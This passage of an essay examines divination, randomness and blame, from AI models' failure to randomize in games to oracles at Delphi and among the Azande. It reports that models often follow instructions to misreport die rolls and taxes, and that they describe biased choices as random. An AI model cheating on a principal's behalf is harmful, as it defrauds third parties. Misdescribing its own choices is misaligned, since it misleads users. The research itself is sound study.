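A model's output may also describe a choice as random when it was not. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined cases in which models had to choose between two options, such as a man and a woman, and their output described the choice as random. Most of the models still favoured one option. A bias described as random choice is worse than an open preference, because somebody who believes the description has no reason to look for the bias.

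### Games that require an unpredictable choice

Leaders are more likely to describe a contest to a chatbot and ask what to do than to ask it for a random number. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found that models could work out the right mixed strategy and then fail to carry it out. The economist Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, studied the problem in more detail with six models, using a game that closely resembles the one between the hunters and the caribou.

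Two players each choose side A or side B at the same time. The pursuer wants them to choose the same side and the evader wants them to choose different ones. In one version, the pursuer gets $800 if both choose A, $200 if both choose B and $100 otherwise. The evader gets $100 if the sides match and $200 if they do not. (The sums were hypothetical.)

If the pursuer chooses A with probability *p*, the evader averages 100*p* + 200(1 − *p*) from choosing A and 200*p* + 100(1 − *p*) from choosing B. These are equal when *p* = 1/2, so the pursuer should choose each side half the time, however large the prize on A is. If the evader chooses A with probability *q*, the pursuer's two averages are equal when

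800*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100*q* + 200(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/8.

The big prize should therefore change only the evader's behaviour. But when the models played the pursuer in games with this ratio of prizes, and reasoned before answering, they chose A in 95% to 99.7% of replies. An evader who knew this would always choose B. The pursuer would then get about $100 a game, instead of the $150 it would average against the same evader by choosing each side half the time.

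In every reply that Foster read from two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model calculated the correct mixture and then gave a reason for choosing one side. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose the side with the big prize. A ruler would not necessarily do better without AI advice, because human players made the same mistake in an earlier experiment, where 96% chose the side with the big prize.

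Foster also removed the opponent and told the models what odds to use. When the odds were unequal, models that reasoned first almost always chose the likelier option, as if a 67% chance were a certainty. When the models were shown their own past choices and told to choose each of two options half the time, five of the six switched between them in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could win most rounds by betting on a switch. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each option, whereas a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of them.

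Foster's successful remedy was to give the models a tool that returned a random number, which they could use or ignore. All six then came close to the odds they were told to use. But in the game, where they had to decide for themselves whether to randomize, several did not draw a random number when the prizes were lopsided.

| Model | How often it drew a random number when prizes were lopsided | Average gap between its choice rates and the correct ones, all games (percentage points) |
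|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Nearly always | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% (largest prize only) | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 7% | 19.1 |

Even with the tool available, an informed opponent could gain about 4% to 14% over the fair result against the last four models in the table. Foster found no clear gain against Haiku and Luna. The risk is again that the player will override the draw, but here it mostly makes its own choice before drawing.

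None of these six was its developer's strongest model, so stronger ones may do better. A careful prompt can also help. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a random-looking string of characters and then works out its choice from it. In 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors, the method protected a model from a strong opponent that exploited its biases under ordinary prompting. The failure therefore comes from how people normally use the models, and users who know about it can correct it.

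### How alike different models' answers are

Most requests for advice allow more than two possible answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 25 models mainly produced versions of "time is a river".

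Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to one request share a topic and usually a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human answers for comparison, and people might be just as repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics, and answers about time were among the least varied.

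They do not dispute that the answers cluster. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time used the metaphor of a river. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

The missing human comparison matters for judging whether AI makes people's ideas more uniform. It matters less for guessing a model's answer, because a guess of the river metaphor will be right about four times in five, whether or not poets would have chosen it too. But these experiments asked for metaphors, so they cannot tell us how alike the models' advice to a government would be.

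### Predicting a rival's advice

Suppose a leader asks a model which of two river crossings to use, and the model recommends the northern one 90% of the time. A rival who asks the same model the same question three times and goes with the majority will identify the favoured crossing 97% of the time, and will predict the leader's actual answer about 88% of the time. If the model chose each crossing with equal probability, the rival could expect to be right only 50% of the time, however many times he asked.

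The rival has to ask nearly the same question, though, because small details can change the answer. When the two sides in Foster's game offered equal prizes, Gemma 4, playing the pursuer, chose whichever option came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. A rival who had seen the prompt could predict every one of those choices, but as long as the order of the options stayed secret, the rival could only guess, as with a coin toss. Confidential reports in the prompt would make prediction harder still.

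Secrecy helps much less when one option is obviously attractive. With the largest prize on A, all six models chose it as pursuers almost every time, so a rival could predict their choice from the stakes alone, without having the same model. Foster warns that experience against one user's AI could help an opponent against everyone else who relies on it, though whether the biases persist in real use is still unknown.

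A rival who heated a shoulder blade of his own would learn nothing about how the leader's had cracked. Omens in the sky are more like a chatbot that both sides use, since an enemy who knew the same list of omens could see the same eclipse and work out what the advisers would tell the king.

Foster advises giving the model the right odds, when somebody knows them, and a random-number tool. A general who knows those odds could draw the number himself.

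## Moving responsibility away from the person who decides

A chance result can be useful even when no enemy is trying to predict it, because nobody has to answer for it. Suppose a chief must decide which of two families will give up a field for a new path. If he picks one, that family will resent him. If an oracle picks that family, they still lose the field, but they may feel that nobody in the village took it from them.

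In this explanation of divination, a person who has to make a choice that will hurt someone hands it to a source that nobody present controls. People act on the source's answer. The losers then have no one to resent, so they don't quarrel with the decision-maker or try to get even.

Any of these steps can fail. The chief might ask only about the field of a family he dislikes, bribe the diviner, or ignore an answer he doesn't want. Even if the losers accept that a spirit chose their field, they might still resent the chief for asking.

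### Spirits and lotteries

George Park's house-site case comes from his 1963 paper, *Divination and Its Social Contexts*, the classic account of how divination depersonalizes a choice. When a man moves away from his relatives, it looks like a judgment on them, and a diviner's approval gives everyone another reason for the move. In Park's view, the diviner shifts responsibility from the man to the heavens, which nobody can argue with.

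If the man proposed the site himself, the approval protects him only if the diviner might have refused. Suppose diviners approve half of all sites. A man who asks one diviner has a 50% chance of approval, but a man who quietly asks three has an 87.5% chance of at least one approval. Relatives who knew he had asked several diviners would have good reason to think he moved because he wanted to.

In a 1959 essay on chance in social affairs, the Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert pointed out that societies openly and officially settle some matters by chance, as when a court draws its jurors by lot in front of a legal witness. He thought Moore's work on the Naskapi was an interesting step towards extending this idea to other decisions. He was also interested in everyday explanations by luck or fortune, which he grouped with the mathematics of probability as "chance theories".

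Such explanations matter for blame. A woman whose name is drawn for a long trial can put it down to bad luck if she believes the draw was fair, and the witness is there to assure her that it was. She knows that nobody chose her, so nobody is responsible for the choice, whereas Park's relatives believe that a spirit made the choice and took on the responsibility. Experiments suggest that this difference affects how much people blame whoever handed the choice over.

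### An omen that created blame

Divination can also give people someone to resent where they had nobody before. The Azande poison oracle did this whenever it convicted a man of adultery. Omens in the sky could direct resentment at the highest officials.

In 7 BCE, Emperor Cheng of the Han dynasty received a report that Mars had stopped at Antares, the bright red star in Scorpius. Chang and Huang (1990), in *Politics Under the Influence of Astronomy in Ancient China*, explain that astrologers took this to mean that the chief minister would fall or the emperor would die. According to the magazine *The World of Chinese* (2020), the emperor accused his chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, of mismanaging the state and bringing disaster on it, and forced him to kill himself. The emperor still died that year.

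Chang and Huang calculated that Mars was actually far from Scorpius, between the constellations Corvus and Virgo, and they conclude that somebody invented the report for political ends. They suggest that people at the time may not have questioned it because they believed heaven could make a planet depart from its predicted path. If so, even an astronomer who had done the same calculation might not have been able to save Zhai.

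As in the usual account of blame-shifting, the emperor shifted a danger from himself to someone else. But the omen also created the charge that he shifted, and somebody at court controlled the omen's source, which was supposed to be beyond anyone's control. The emperor still made the decision, because the omen allowed the victim to be either him or someone else, and he chose someone else.

A ruler could also lose respect by passing an omen's bad luck to someone else. In an older story that The World of Chinese calls essentially a fable, Lord Jing of the state of Song faced the same omen in 480 BCE. His astrologer offered to transfer the bad luck to his chancellor, his people or the harvest. Lord Jing refused, and Mars moved away that night. The story appeared in two well-known books, one of them a history, before Emperor Cheng's time, so educated people at his court could easily have known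 it and compared him with Lord Jing.

How much an oracle shields a ruler from blame probably depends a good deal on the kind of question. If it tells a village which field to use, it can spare the chief some blame. But when the question is who caused a misfortune, the oracle has to blame somebody, and a ruler's enemies can use it as well as the ruler can.

### Handing the choice to a deputy or a die

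Economists have measured something like resentment in the laboratory, though nobody measured it in Han China. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four. Each group had 20 points to share, worth 3 Swiss francs each. One player, the decider, could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and a deputy 9 each and the two receivers 1 each. In the main version, he could also hand the decision to the deputy, who then had to choose between the same two options. One receiver, picked at random, could then pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players.

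In another version, the decider could instead hand the choice to a computerized die, which everyone knew would select the unfair split 40% of the time. In a third version, the decider could choose the fair split or delegate, but could not choose the unfair split himself.

| How the unfair split came about | Average loss to the decider (points) | Average loss to the deputy (points) |
|---|---|---|
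| Decider chose it, but could have used the deputy | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Deputy chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Decider chose it, but could have used the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| Die selected it | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| Deputy chose it, and the decider could not have | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Using the deputy cut the decider's punishment for an unfair result by 69%, and using the die cut it by 36%. Receivers took about 5 points from the two players together whether the decider or the deputy made the unfair choice, so most of the blame moved to the deputy. When the die selected the unfair split, the total fell to 3.7 points, so some of the blame disappeared, but the decider still bore most of the rest.

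The lower punishment made using the die worthwhile. Deciders who used it ended up with 5.07 points on average, compared with 4.82 for those who chose the fair split and 4.36 for those who chose the unfair one, though these gaps are small and statistically rather weak. If receivers had punished an unfair result from the die as heavily as an unfair choice, deciders who used the die would have ended up with only about 4.4 points, less than if they had chosen the fair split.

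The threat of punishment also seems to have been a reason to delegate. The share of deciders who used the deputy was 17% when receivers could not punish anyone and 56% when they could. Bartling and Fischbacher also had some groups play ten rounds to see whether the receivers would catch on to this, but they kept punishing mainly the deputies. The share of decisions delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

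### Who made the bad result more likely?

Bartling and Fischbacher propose a simple measure of responsibility. People are responsible for a bad result only if they made it more likely, and they share responsibility in proportion to how much each of them raised its probability.

In the main version of the game, 17% of deciders chose the unfair split themselves, and another 56% handed the choice to deputies, who chose it 40% of the time. The probability of an unfair result was therefore about 39% before anybody acted:

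0.17 + 0.56 × 0.4 ≈ 0.39.

A decider who delegated raised the probability of an unfair split only to 40%, and a deputy who then chose that split raised it from 40% to 100%. If receivers had roughly accurate expectations, the deputy bears about 99% of the responsibility under this measure. The receivers still gave the decider a quarter of the punishment, perhaps because he could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't.

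The measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so someone who makes a bad result more likely by using a die is fully responsible if it happens. Oddly, this can make the chief's responsibility in the path example depend on which family loses the draw. Suppose one of the two families is his own kin, and the villagers think there is a 90% chance that he will take the other family's field. He surprises them by drawing lots, so each family now has a 50% chance of losing. He bears no responsibility if the other family loses, because the draw reduced its risk, but he bears all of it if his kin lose, because he raised their risk from 10% to 50% and nobody else had any part in it.

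Drawing lots would then best protect a ruler from blame by people who expected him to treat them badly, but would expose him to blame from his friends. This suggests that rulers with a reputation for favouritism had the most to gain from an oracle, at least among people who thought its answers were luck. Believers might see the oracle as having made a choice, as the deputy did. None of the experiments included an oracle that the receivers believed in, so the figures for the die may well understate how much protection a real oracle gave.

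It probably also matters whether the ruler had to consult the oracle. Bartling and Fischbacher cite a 1995 experiment by Blount in which people could accept or reject a proposed split of money. They accepted small offers more often from a random device than from a person, because the device gave them nobody to be angry with. But in the Zurich game the decider had chosen to use the die, and receivers held that against him. If custom required a ruler to consult the oracle before every war, he would be closer to Blount's case than a ruler who asked only when it suited him.

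### Intermediaries with little or no power

Delegation can make the outcome itself worse. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone else or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases got close to nothing. According to Bartling and Fischbacher, this happens because the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, and the agent feels that he is only following orders. Someone who can hire an agent can also look for a ruthless one. A ruler may be able to do the same with diviners, though not with the shoulder blades they read.

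An intermediary can be blamed even when he had no fair option. Hill's *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability* describes a result by Grossman and Oexl in which deciders escaped some punishment by passing the decision to someone who could choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers punished this intermediary more when he chose the split than when the decider picked one directly. In another version, he could only start a random draw between the two splits, and he received no extra punishment.

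By this logic, the operator of the Azande oracle, who gave poison to a fowl and waited, would have been hard to blame. A diviner who interpreted a pattern made a visible choice, and a ruler could later blame him for it. Diviners would therefore have had a reason to prefer procedures in which they appeared to do little.

Hill cautions that these games measure immoral behaviour only indirectly, because they assume players regard an unequal split as wrong. The stakes are also small. A student who loses a few francs in an hour-long experiment may be satisfied with punishing the person who made the last move, but a family that loses its land has years to work out who arranged the consultation.

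People also object when they notice someone trying to shift blame. Garofalo and Rott (2018), in *Shifting Blame*, studied decision-makers who announced an unfair decision through a spokesperson. When this looked like an attempt to avoid blame, receivers punished both more heavily. A ruler who sends a diviner to deliver bad news may therefore be worse off than one who delivers it himself, unless people believe the diviner's procedure really determined the decision.

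Delegation has another drawback for a ruler. Yang and Potters found that people got more credit for a fair decision when they made it themselves than when a delegate made it. Machiavelli, whom Bartling and Fischbacher quote, advised princes to delegate unpopular measures and keep the means of winning favours in their own hands. But if a prince consults an oracle only before unpopular decisions, his subjects will learn that he does it to avoid blame. To hide this, he has to consult it before some popular decisions too, and give up some of the credit for them.

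### Judges and their algorithms

Some legal scholars fear that officials will use algorithms to avoid blame. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant then commits a crime, the score is on file as evidence against the decision, so following it looks safer. In Kentucky, a lenient recommendation made judges about 50% more likely to set lenient bail in borderline cases. Albright, who found this, thinks the judges expected part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if things went wrong.

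A test from before chatbots were widely used suggests that such judges may be mistaken. About 2,800 American adults read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Some participants read that the judge decided alone, and others that an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised the judge, who had either followed or rejected the advice. All of them then rated how much each party was to blame.

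Respondents blamed a judge who followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation more than a judge who decided alone, by about 9% of the scale. A judge who ignored an algorithm's recommendation of prison was also blamed more than one who decided alone, by about 6%. Respondents blamed the algorithm too, but this didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the officer or both made no significant difference.

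These effects are small, and in a follow-up with 1,423 people they were even smaller and could have been due to chance. The follow-up suggests why the advice didn't help. Respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think that the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. One respondent commented that judges "hold the office". When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least.

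Differences in how researchers measured blame may explain part of the contrast with the Zurich game. Receivers there could take away at most seven points, so each point they took from the deputy was one they couldn't take from the decider. Survey respondents could blame everyone as much as they liked. Voters are more like the survey respondents, since they can blame an algorithm without blaming a minister any less.

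In another experiment, by contrast, advice did protect the person who took it. The experiment described apparently biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and health care. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed to the decision, and a human adviser's contribution reduced responsibility about as much. The results may differ because people can easily imagine bias entering a decision through the advice, while a judge who frees a dangerous driver seems to have misjudged the defendant. In both experiments, it mattered little whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

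When people object to what an AI system has done, they mostly blame the humans involved. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people who saw an algorithm's decision as unfair or harmful blamed its designers and users more, while their blame of the system itself hardly changed. Whether the system could explain its decisions did not affect blame. This was also an early result, and attitudes may have changed as people have got used to talking to AI systems.

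An organization that relies on AI may not want to blame it. In a lawsuit over its use of a prediction system called nH Predict, the American health insurer UnitedHealth has argued that the system was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every decision about coverage. Blaming the system would have meant admitting that a machine had decided whether patients got care.

### Letting a machine do the whole task

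A leader can also hand over a task completely, and a machine may then offer more protection from blame than a person would. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2022) gave participants five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether to submit their own results or an agent's, knowing that the choice would affect another player's pay. The agent was another participant for some and, for others, an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The affected player could then reward or punish the person who had made the choice.

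When the agent did well, people who had relied on it fared the same whether it was human or artificial. When it did badly, those who had relied on the algorithm fared significantly better than those who had relied on a human. This may be because a machine's failure seems further outside the delegator's control. Participants evidently didn't expect this, because they were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. Albright's explanation for the Kentucky judges is the reverse, since they would have been counting on protection that they may not have had.

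This result is compatible with the one about the judge, because the participants in the puzzle experiment had no special duty to do the work themselves, while a judge has a duty to judge personally. A president who let an AI system schedule road repairs might be in the participants' position, but one who let it decide on a war would surely be in the judge's.

Delegation can also ease a person's own conscience. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people saw ten die rolls and got a cent for each spot they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The rest instructed a simple program to report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to specify what it should report for each roll, and about 50% when they chose example data to train it on. When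 they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

The dial let people get the benefit of a lie without having to spell it out. This vagueness seems to have mattered more than the fact that they were instructing a machine. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary words, only about 25% said they had asked for any cheating, and the rate was about the same for human and AI agents. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, however, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they wanted AI agents to declare 83% of their income and human agents 85%.

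The agents' behaviour differed much more. Human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 followed about 95% of these instructions in the die task and about 60% in the tax task. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the instructions reduced the models' compliance the most, but usually didn't eliminate it. Today's models may behave differently.

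A human aide can restrain a leader as well as take the blame. Suppose a minister wants to cut spending on disability benefits without deciding who will lose them. An official might ask who is supposed to suffer, or refuse, or tell a newspaper. An AI system given the goal of saving 10% might simply produce a list. Obscure oracles let kings choose an interpretation after they had the answer, whereas the minister is vague earlier, when making the request. But requests to an AI system can leave a record, so the minister may not be able to credibly deny responsibility at an inquiry.

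### AI compared with advisers and oracles

When a leader takes advice and then decides, an AI system seems to shield the leader from blame about as well as a human adviser does, which may be hardly at all. The puzzle experiment suggests that a machine shields the leader better than a person does when the leader hands over a whole task and it goes wrong, but this is a single laboratory result involving small sums of money.

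A human adviser has a large advantage over an AI system because people can punish him. Bartling and Fischbacher quote the political scientist Pendleton Herring, who wrote in 1940 that an American president should hand responsibility for particular objectives to subordinates, as a supreme commander does to his generals, so that he can disgrace and remove those who fail. A president who announces that he has stopped using a chatbot will not satisfy anyone in the same way. Feier and colleagues discuss the philosopher John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish a wrongdoer for harm done by a machine but can find no suitable one. They may then turn on someone who isn't to blame. After a self-driving car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, some residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. A leader who has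 just taken an AI system's advice could become a target too.

The comparison with an oracle is harder, because the evidence for oracles is mainly Park's reasoning and the experiments with dice. Still, an AI system seems to protect a leader from blame less well than an oracle does wherever the losers believe in the oracle. It fails at the second step because the leader has much control over the source. The leader chooses the system and words the question, and small changes in wording can change the answer. The leader can also ask again in seconds, whereas Park's client would have had to visit another diviner and hope that his relatives didn't hear about it. The leader is usually free to ignore the answer too, so people can reasonably treat the decision as the leader's own.

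An AI system would be more like an oracle if the law fixed the wording of the question, allowed officials to ask it only once and required them to follow the recommendation. People who lost out would then have less reason to resent the official who carried out the decision, and more reason to resent whoever wrote the law or chose the system.

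## Getting rivals to accept one course of action

The chief who had to choose between two families' fields could impose a decision, but two neighbours with a grudge, or two states with a disputed border, may have nobody above them who can. Each side wants to get its way but would rather give in than fight. An oracle could help by picking which side gives in, provided that both accept the answer.

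Leeson developed this idea into a model of the Azande poison oracle. He studies what he calls low-grade conflict, the slights and jealousies of people who live side by side. In his example, one man boasts constantly and feels insulted when nobody praises him, while his neighbour hates boasting and rarely praises anyone. Each offends the other just by behaving as he normally does, and no court can order them to get along.

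### Two neighbours and an apology

In the model, each neighbour either stands firm and waits for an apology or backs down and offers one, without knowing what the other will do. If one stands firm and the other backs down, they get *y* and 0. If both back down, each gets *y*/2. If both stand firm, the grudge grows into an open clash and each gets *x*, which is negative. With *y* = 4 and *x* = −3, a man's own payoffs are:

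| | Neighbour stands firm | Neighbour backs down |
|---|---|---|
| He stands firm | −3 | 4 |
| He backs down | 0 | 2 |

The neighbours would avoid clashes if one of them always backed down, but they are equally strong, so nothing about them determines which one should. Leeson therefore assumes that each stands firm with some probability *p*. Against such a neighbour, standing firm is worth −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) and backing down is worth 2(1 − *p*). The two options are equally good when *p* = 0.4, or in general when *p* = *y*/(*y* − 2*x*). The men then clash 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and each has an expected payoff of 1.2.

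Now suppose they consult an oracle that is equally likely to find either man in the right. The man it favours stands firm and the other backs down. The favoured man gets 4, but would get only 2 if he backed down. The other gets 0, but would get −3 if he stood firm. Neither can gain by disobeying if he expects the other to obey, so this is a correlated equilibrium, an idea that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The neighbours never clash, and each gets 2 on average.

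Moore's hunters needed a random result that the caribou couldn't predict, whereas these neighbours need a result that both can see. It doesn't have to be random, since the men would also average 2 each if they took turns at apologizing. But people who dislike each other could easily disagree about whose turn it was.

In this model, an oracle adds least where a clash would be most ruinous, because fear already prevents many clashes. If a clash costs each man 10 instead of 3, the men stand firm less often, clash less than 3% of the time and expect about 1.67 each without an oracle. The oracle then adds only 0.33, compared with 0.8 when a clash costs 3. The model therefore fits village quarrels better than wars, unless rulers are worse than villagers at judging the danger.

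### How well the model fits the Azande

The Azande blamed witchcraft for failed crops, bad hunts and illness, and a man asked the oracle only about people he was on bad terms with. Leeson argues that asking about witchcraft therefore settled the grudge indirectly. If the oracle convicted a neighbour, a messenger laid the dead fowl's wing in front of him. The neighbour would reply, in a tone of voice prescribed by custom, that he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blow out some water as a sign of goodwill. Since the Azande believed that a man could bewitch others without knowing it, he could apologize without admitting malice. If the oracle cleared him, the man who had asked was supposed to drop his suspicion and be friendly again.

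Leeson counts this renewed friendliness as an implicit apology, which seems generous. The consulter might receive a formal apology, and at worst he had to stop being cold to someone, whereas the neighbour might have to humble himself in front of a messenger. Their stakes were therefore less equal than Leeson assumes in his model.

Access to the oracle was also unequal. Poison and fowls were expensive, so the men who owned them were usually older, married householders. Custom barred women from consulting the oracle themselves, and poor men had to ask a relative or patron to do it for them. Leeson accepts that quarrels involving women and the poor were the most likely to go unresolved. He doesn't think unequal access made the verdicts unfair, because people believed nobody could manipulate the poison. But a rich man could still choose when to ask and whom to ask about.

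Leeson relies on the reversed second test to correct for bias in the answers, since it evens out the odds. He adds that fowls died in 22 of the 49 tests that Evans-Pritchard watched. That count is only weak evidence against bias, because one batch of poison that killed nearly every fowl and another that killed hardly any could produce the same total.

The odds don't have to be even. A man who wins at least 30% of the time does better with the oracle than without it, since 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Both neighbours would therefore accept an oracle that favoured one of them by 70 to 30. They might not accept a single test as a shortcut. If a fowl's death meant guilt and the poison killed 80% of fowls, the accused neighbour would win only 20% of the time and expect 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

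The model also requires trust, mainly that the other person will follow the oracle's verdict. A man the oracle finds in the wrong should back down if he thinks his neighbour is at least 40% likely to stand firm. A man it finds in the right should stand firm if he thinks his neighbour is at least 60% likely to back down. So even a man who secretly doubts the oracle should back down if he expects his neighbour to stand firm. Shared faith in the oracle is one source of this confidence, and Leeson cites Evans-Pritchard's report that all Azande believed the poison oracle does not err. The witnesses at a consultation also made it hard to lie about the result.

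Leeson has no comparison of quarrels settled with and without the oracle, and he notes that nobody recorded how often people consulted it. His evidence shows that the oracle had the features a peacemaker would need, and he infers from its long survival that it was useful. But the poison oracle has since disappeared. According to Markó, in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic*, the Azande now use an oracle borrowed from a neighbouring people, in which the operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where it dies and how it lies. The replacement suggests a lasting demand for verdicts, which Markó thinks grows in times of upheaval. But chiefs have been bringing the new oracle under bureaucratic control to extend their power as judges. An oracle controlled by a chief is of little use to a villager whose quarrel is with that chief, though it may suit two villagers who are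 quarrelling with each other.

### When one side is stronger

Leeson's neighbours are equally strong, but rivals often aren't. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013), in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, tested what happens when one rival is stronger. Pairs of students competed for a prize of 100 francs, a laboratory currency. Each could spend up to 100 francs to improve his chance of winning, and neither got the money back. One player's spending counted 1.5 times as much as the other's in some pairs and 4 times as much in others. In half of the sessions, the players could first agree to decide the winner by a fair coin toss, and the computer enforced the result.

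Players who cared only about money should have accepted the coin in the nearly equal pairs. If they fought, each should have spent 24 francs, and the stronger would have won 60% of the time and averaged 36 francs, compared with 50 from the coin. In the unequal pairs, each should have spent 16 francs. The stronger player would have won 80% of the time and averaged 64 francs, so he should have refused the coin. Fighting becomes the better choice for the stronger player when he is more than about 2.4 times as strong as his rival.

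| | Nearly equal (1.5 to 1) | Unequal (4 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of rounds with a fight, coin on offer | 0% | 100% |
| Actual share | 40% | 63% |
| Stronger player refused the coin | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker player refused the coin | 13% | 6% |
| Pair's total earnings, no coin on offer | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Pair's total earnings, coin on offer | 75.8 | 76.1 |

The coin prevented much of the waste even in the unequal pairs, which the theory did not predict. Accepting it may not have taken much generosity from the stronger players. Without a coin, both sides overspent and the stronger player averaged only 55 francs instead of 64, so a coin toss worth 50 gave him only 5 francs less. Stronger players also refused the coin more often as the session went on.

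A coin weighted toward the stronger player could have done better. In the unequal pairs, both players should prefer such a coin to a fight if it gives the stronger one between a 64% and a 96% chance of the prize, because the weaker one expects only 4 francs from fighting. So an oracle that treats unequal powers equally may lose the consent of the stronger power, which it needs most.

These players could not back out once they had agreed to the coin. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), players in equally strong pairs could. The loser of a toss could still fight, which was worth about 25 francs on average, while accepting the result was worth nothing. Losers still accepted 58% of the time when the computer tossed the coin automatically, and 61% when both players had chosen to see the toss. When both had paid 5 francs to see it, losers accepted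 78% of the time. The fee probably screened out people who didn't intend to honour the result, but it deterred so many players that pairs who had to pay for a toss avoided a fight in only 20% of rounds, compared with 54% for pairs with the automatic toss.

Each pair played 30 rounds together, so a loser who accepted could hope the other player would do the same next time. Neighbours and long-standing rival cities are in a similar position, but a state that expects the next war to destroy it doesn't expect a next time.

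### Neutral ground at Delphi

In *Lessons from Delphi*, Iannaccone, Haight and Rubin (2011) extend the argument from neighbours to states. They argue that the sanctuary at Delphi gained its authority because no major Greek city controlled it, and they call such a place a "neutral nexus".

Suppose a ruler's own shrine is worth 5 to him, since he can influence its priests. A distant shrine is worth 2 if hardly anyone else uses it, and 8 if ten other rulers do, because its approval then impresses more people and he is less likely to have arranged it. No ruler would go there alone, but once the others were there, none would want to leave. If they all used their own shrines, though, none would want to switch either, so the model can't explain how they came to meet at Delphi.

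Iannaccone and colleagues take their historical evidence from Delphi. Around 600 BCE, the Amphictyony, a league of Greek peoples, freed Delphi from local control. Cities consulted the oracle about borders, wars, laws and new colonies, and the number of known consultations rose steeply. The number fell again in the fourth century, and Delphi never recovered its political role after Philip of Macedon came to dominate Greece. One dominant ruler had no need for a neutral meeting place, much as the stronger players in the unequal pairs had less use for a coin. The fall fits the theory better than the rise does, because the article also dates the rapid rise to the seventh century, before the league intervened. The figures also include only consultations that ancient writers happened to preserve.

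A city might accept an answer that went against it if it thought the oracle was well informed. An earlier paper by Colleen Berndt and Iannaccone, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Oracle At Delphi Worked, When Independent* (2005), suggested that it was, because visitors came from far away and waited a long time, so the priests heard a lot of news. The later article gives this explanation less weight, because the visitors could gather news themselves and priests open to information would also be open to bribes. The Spartan admiral Lysander did try to bribe the oracle to support his plans. The article argues instead that the answers were partly random and tended to favour the existing state of affairs. A losing city might accept such an answer because its leaders believed in the god, or because they knew that everyone else would act as if they believed.

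An oracle's tendency to favour the status quo might also have helped when one rival was more powerful than the other. If the stronger city already held more land, an oracle that usually left borders alone would have worked rather like the unfair coin.

Delphi's neutrality was never complete. *Athens and Delphi in the Classical Period* (Bowden, 2020) recounts a war in the mid-fifth century over whether Delphi should belong to the league of surrounding Phocian cities. Athens supported the Phocians and Sparta opposed them. According to Plutarch, both powers gained the right to consult the oracle ahead of less favoured cities as a result. When they later made a truce and then a peace treaty during the Peloponnesian War, the first terms covered access to the sanctuary and Delphi's independence. Each wanted privileges there, but evidently neither was willing to let the other shut it out.

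### The sealed jugs

An Athenian decree of 352/1 BCE, translated in *Believing in Oracles* (Bowden 2018), describes one consultation in unusual detail. The consultation was about land on the border with Megara that belonged to the sanctuary of Demeter and Kore at Eleusis. The land had no boundary stones, and by tradition nobody farmed it. The Athenians wanted to rent out its edges to pay for repairs to the sanctuary. This led to a dispute with the Megarians and some military activity, after which the parties agreed to mark the boundary. The Athenians also decided to ask Apollo whether they should farm the edges.

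They didn't put the question to Delphi directly. The decree laid down these steps:

1. An official wrote "lease the land" on one sheet of tin and "leave it untilled" on another, in longer and more formal words. The sheets were identical in size and shape.
2. Another official wrapped each sheet in wool, put both into a bronze jug in front of the assembly and shook it.
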